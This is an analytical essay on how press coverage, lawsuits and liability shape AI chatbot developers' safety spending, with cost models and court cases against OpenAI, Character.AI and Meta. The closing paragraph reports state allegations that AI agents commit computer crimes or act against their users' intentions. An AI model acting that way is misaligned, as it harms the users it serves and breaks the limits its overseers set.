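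Coverage still helps litigation because it can bring forward plaintiffs and gives an elected attorney general a reason to spend money on a case. But lawsuits also rely on companies' internal documents, which reporters did not create. Meta's documents about attracting children were prominent in Kaley's trial, as tobacco companies' documents were in theirs. Law firms also move between industries, and lawyers who have done this need less help from reporters to find the next defendant. The firm representing Kentucky helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

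### Announcements and spending

A new feature does not show how much a company spent, or whether it spent more than it had already planned. OpenAI's 120-day plan included work that was under way before the suit, and moving up an announcement costs a company much less than moving up the engineering. The best evidence of real work is the improvement in OpenAI's own test results, but those measure output rather than spending.

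Aaronson and Moreno examined the websites and technical reports of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek around the end of 2025. They found that the technical reports revealed little about how the companies protected individual users, and that none of the four websites named anyone accountable for responsible AI. They found no policy on self-harm on xAI's website, five months after its chatbot Grok made headlines by praising Hitler. A company may have safeguards that it doesn't describe, so the study is better evidence that the companies disclose little than that they spend little on safety.

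The states' suits against OpenAI come closest to an argument about spending. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, including a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfil. Computing power is expensive and a company can measure it, so discovery could show how much OpenAI used for safety each year. These figures would be more informative than a list of features, although they would cover long-term research as well as protection for people in distress.

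Such suits can also make announcements more honest. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375m after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. A developer that promises safeguards in response to a bad headline now has to consider that a prosecutor may compare the promise with the product. It could spend enough to keep its word, or it could say less.

A company that fears blame may also want to know less about what its users are doing. In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that defence only from companies that were unaware of a danger, developers will have an incentive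 not to monitor conversations. OpenAI has so far published estimates of how many users are in crisis, even though plaintiffs can use them against it. Reporters who treat every estimate as a confession give the company more reason to stop.

### Visible fixes and neglected risks

Critics object that pressure from the press leads companies to fix whatever was in the news and neglect everything else. Parental controls address the problem in a story about Adam Raine, but they do nothing for an adult with delusions, or for a child whose parents think the chatbot only helps with homework. They also let a company that is blamed for its design respond by making parents responsible for part of the solution.

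The Kentucky Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that Character.AI's ban for under-18s removed only open-ended chats, and that they could still use a feature called Stories to set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters. Child-safety advocates praised the ban when it was announced, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages and whether the ban would address broader harms. Teenagers can also move to another app, as Meta argued about its own settlement when it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. The argument suits Meta's interests, but it is also a good reason to prefer industry-wide rules to pressure on one company.

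The reply to the critics is that work on a publicised harm can also reduce others. A developer that has learned to recognise suicidal users can consult the same clinical advisers about other harms and adapt its classifiers, test conversations and procedure for urgent cases. OpenAI's October 2025 update, which came after a suit about suicide, also improved ChatGPT's responses to mania and emotional dependence. This gives the reply some support, though reporters had covered those problems too. Kalaignanam and colleagues found that carmakers' reliability improved after larger recalls, which also suggests that a company can learn more from a failure than how to fix one part.

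In the model, the effect on unreported harms depends on this overlap. Suppose the chatbot causes another 200 harms a year that nobody reports and that cost the developer nothing. The developer would spend nothing on them directly. If the $30.0m it spends on the publicised harms works a fifth as well on the unreported ones, that spending also prevents about 90 of them. If there is no overlap, it prevents none. If the developer has a fixed number of safety engineers and moves them from the unreported problem to the publicised one, the unreported harms could increase. Outsiders can't tell which case is closest to the truth because the companies don't publish how they divide their staff.

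For the most severe risks, a more basic problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. Character.AI, once valued at over $1bn, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32m. Running costs of millions of dollars a month, described in *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, were probably part of the reason, so its failure doesn't show that blame alone can bankrupt a developer. But a bankrupt company has little more to lose from another lawsuit, and families who sue it must compete with its other creditors. This is one reason plaintiffs also sued Google.

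The same limit applies to a company that is worth far more but could cause far more damage. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a developer's system causes a $10 trillion disaster, and that the developer would lose its entire $500bn value. With k still at 0.1, its best choice is to spend $39.1m a year on prevention, which leaves a yearly risk of one in 50,000. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would spend $69.1m and leave a risk of one in a million. Stories about chatbot deaths barely affect either figure, and reporters have no victim to describe when a disaster has not happened.

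Things other than press coverage also direct attention to severe risks. Aaronson and Moreno found that xAI's documents concentrate on preventing large-scale harm and contain little detail on protecting individual users, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. OpenAI publishes a framework for biological and chemical dangers, which have not featured in the families' lawsuits. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 complained about publicised deaths, but also about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, citing the company's recent admissions. Iowa brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Lawyers who began with stories about teenagers have therefore added at least one less familiar risk to the company's expected costs.
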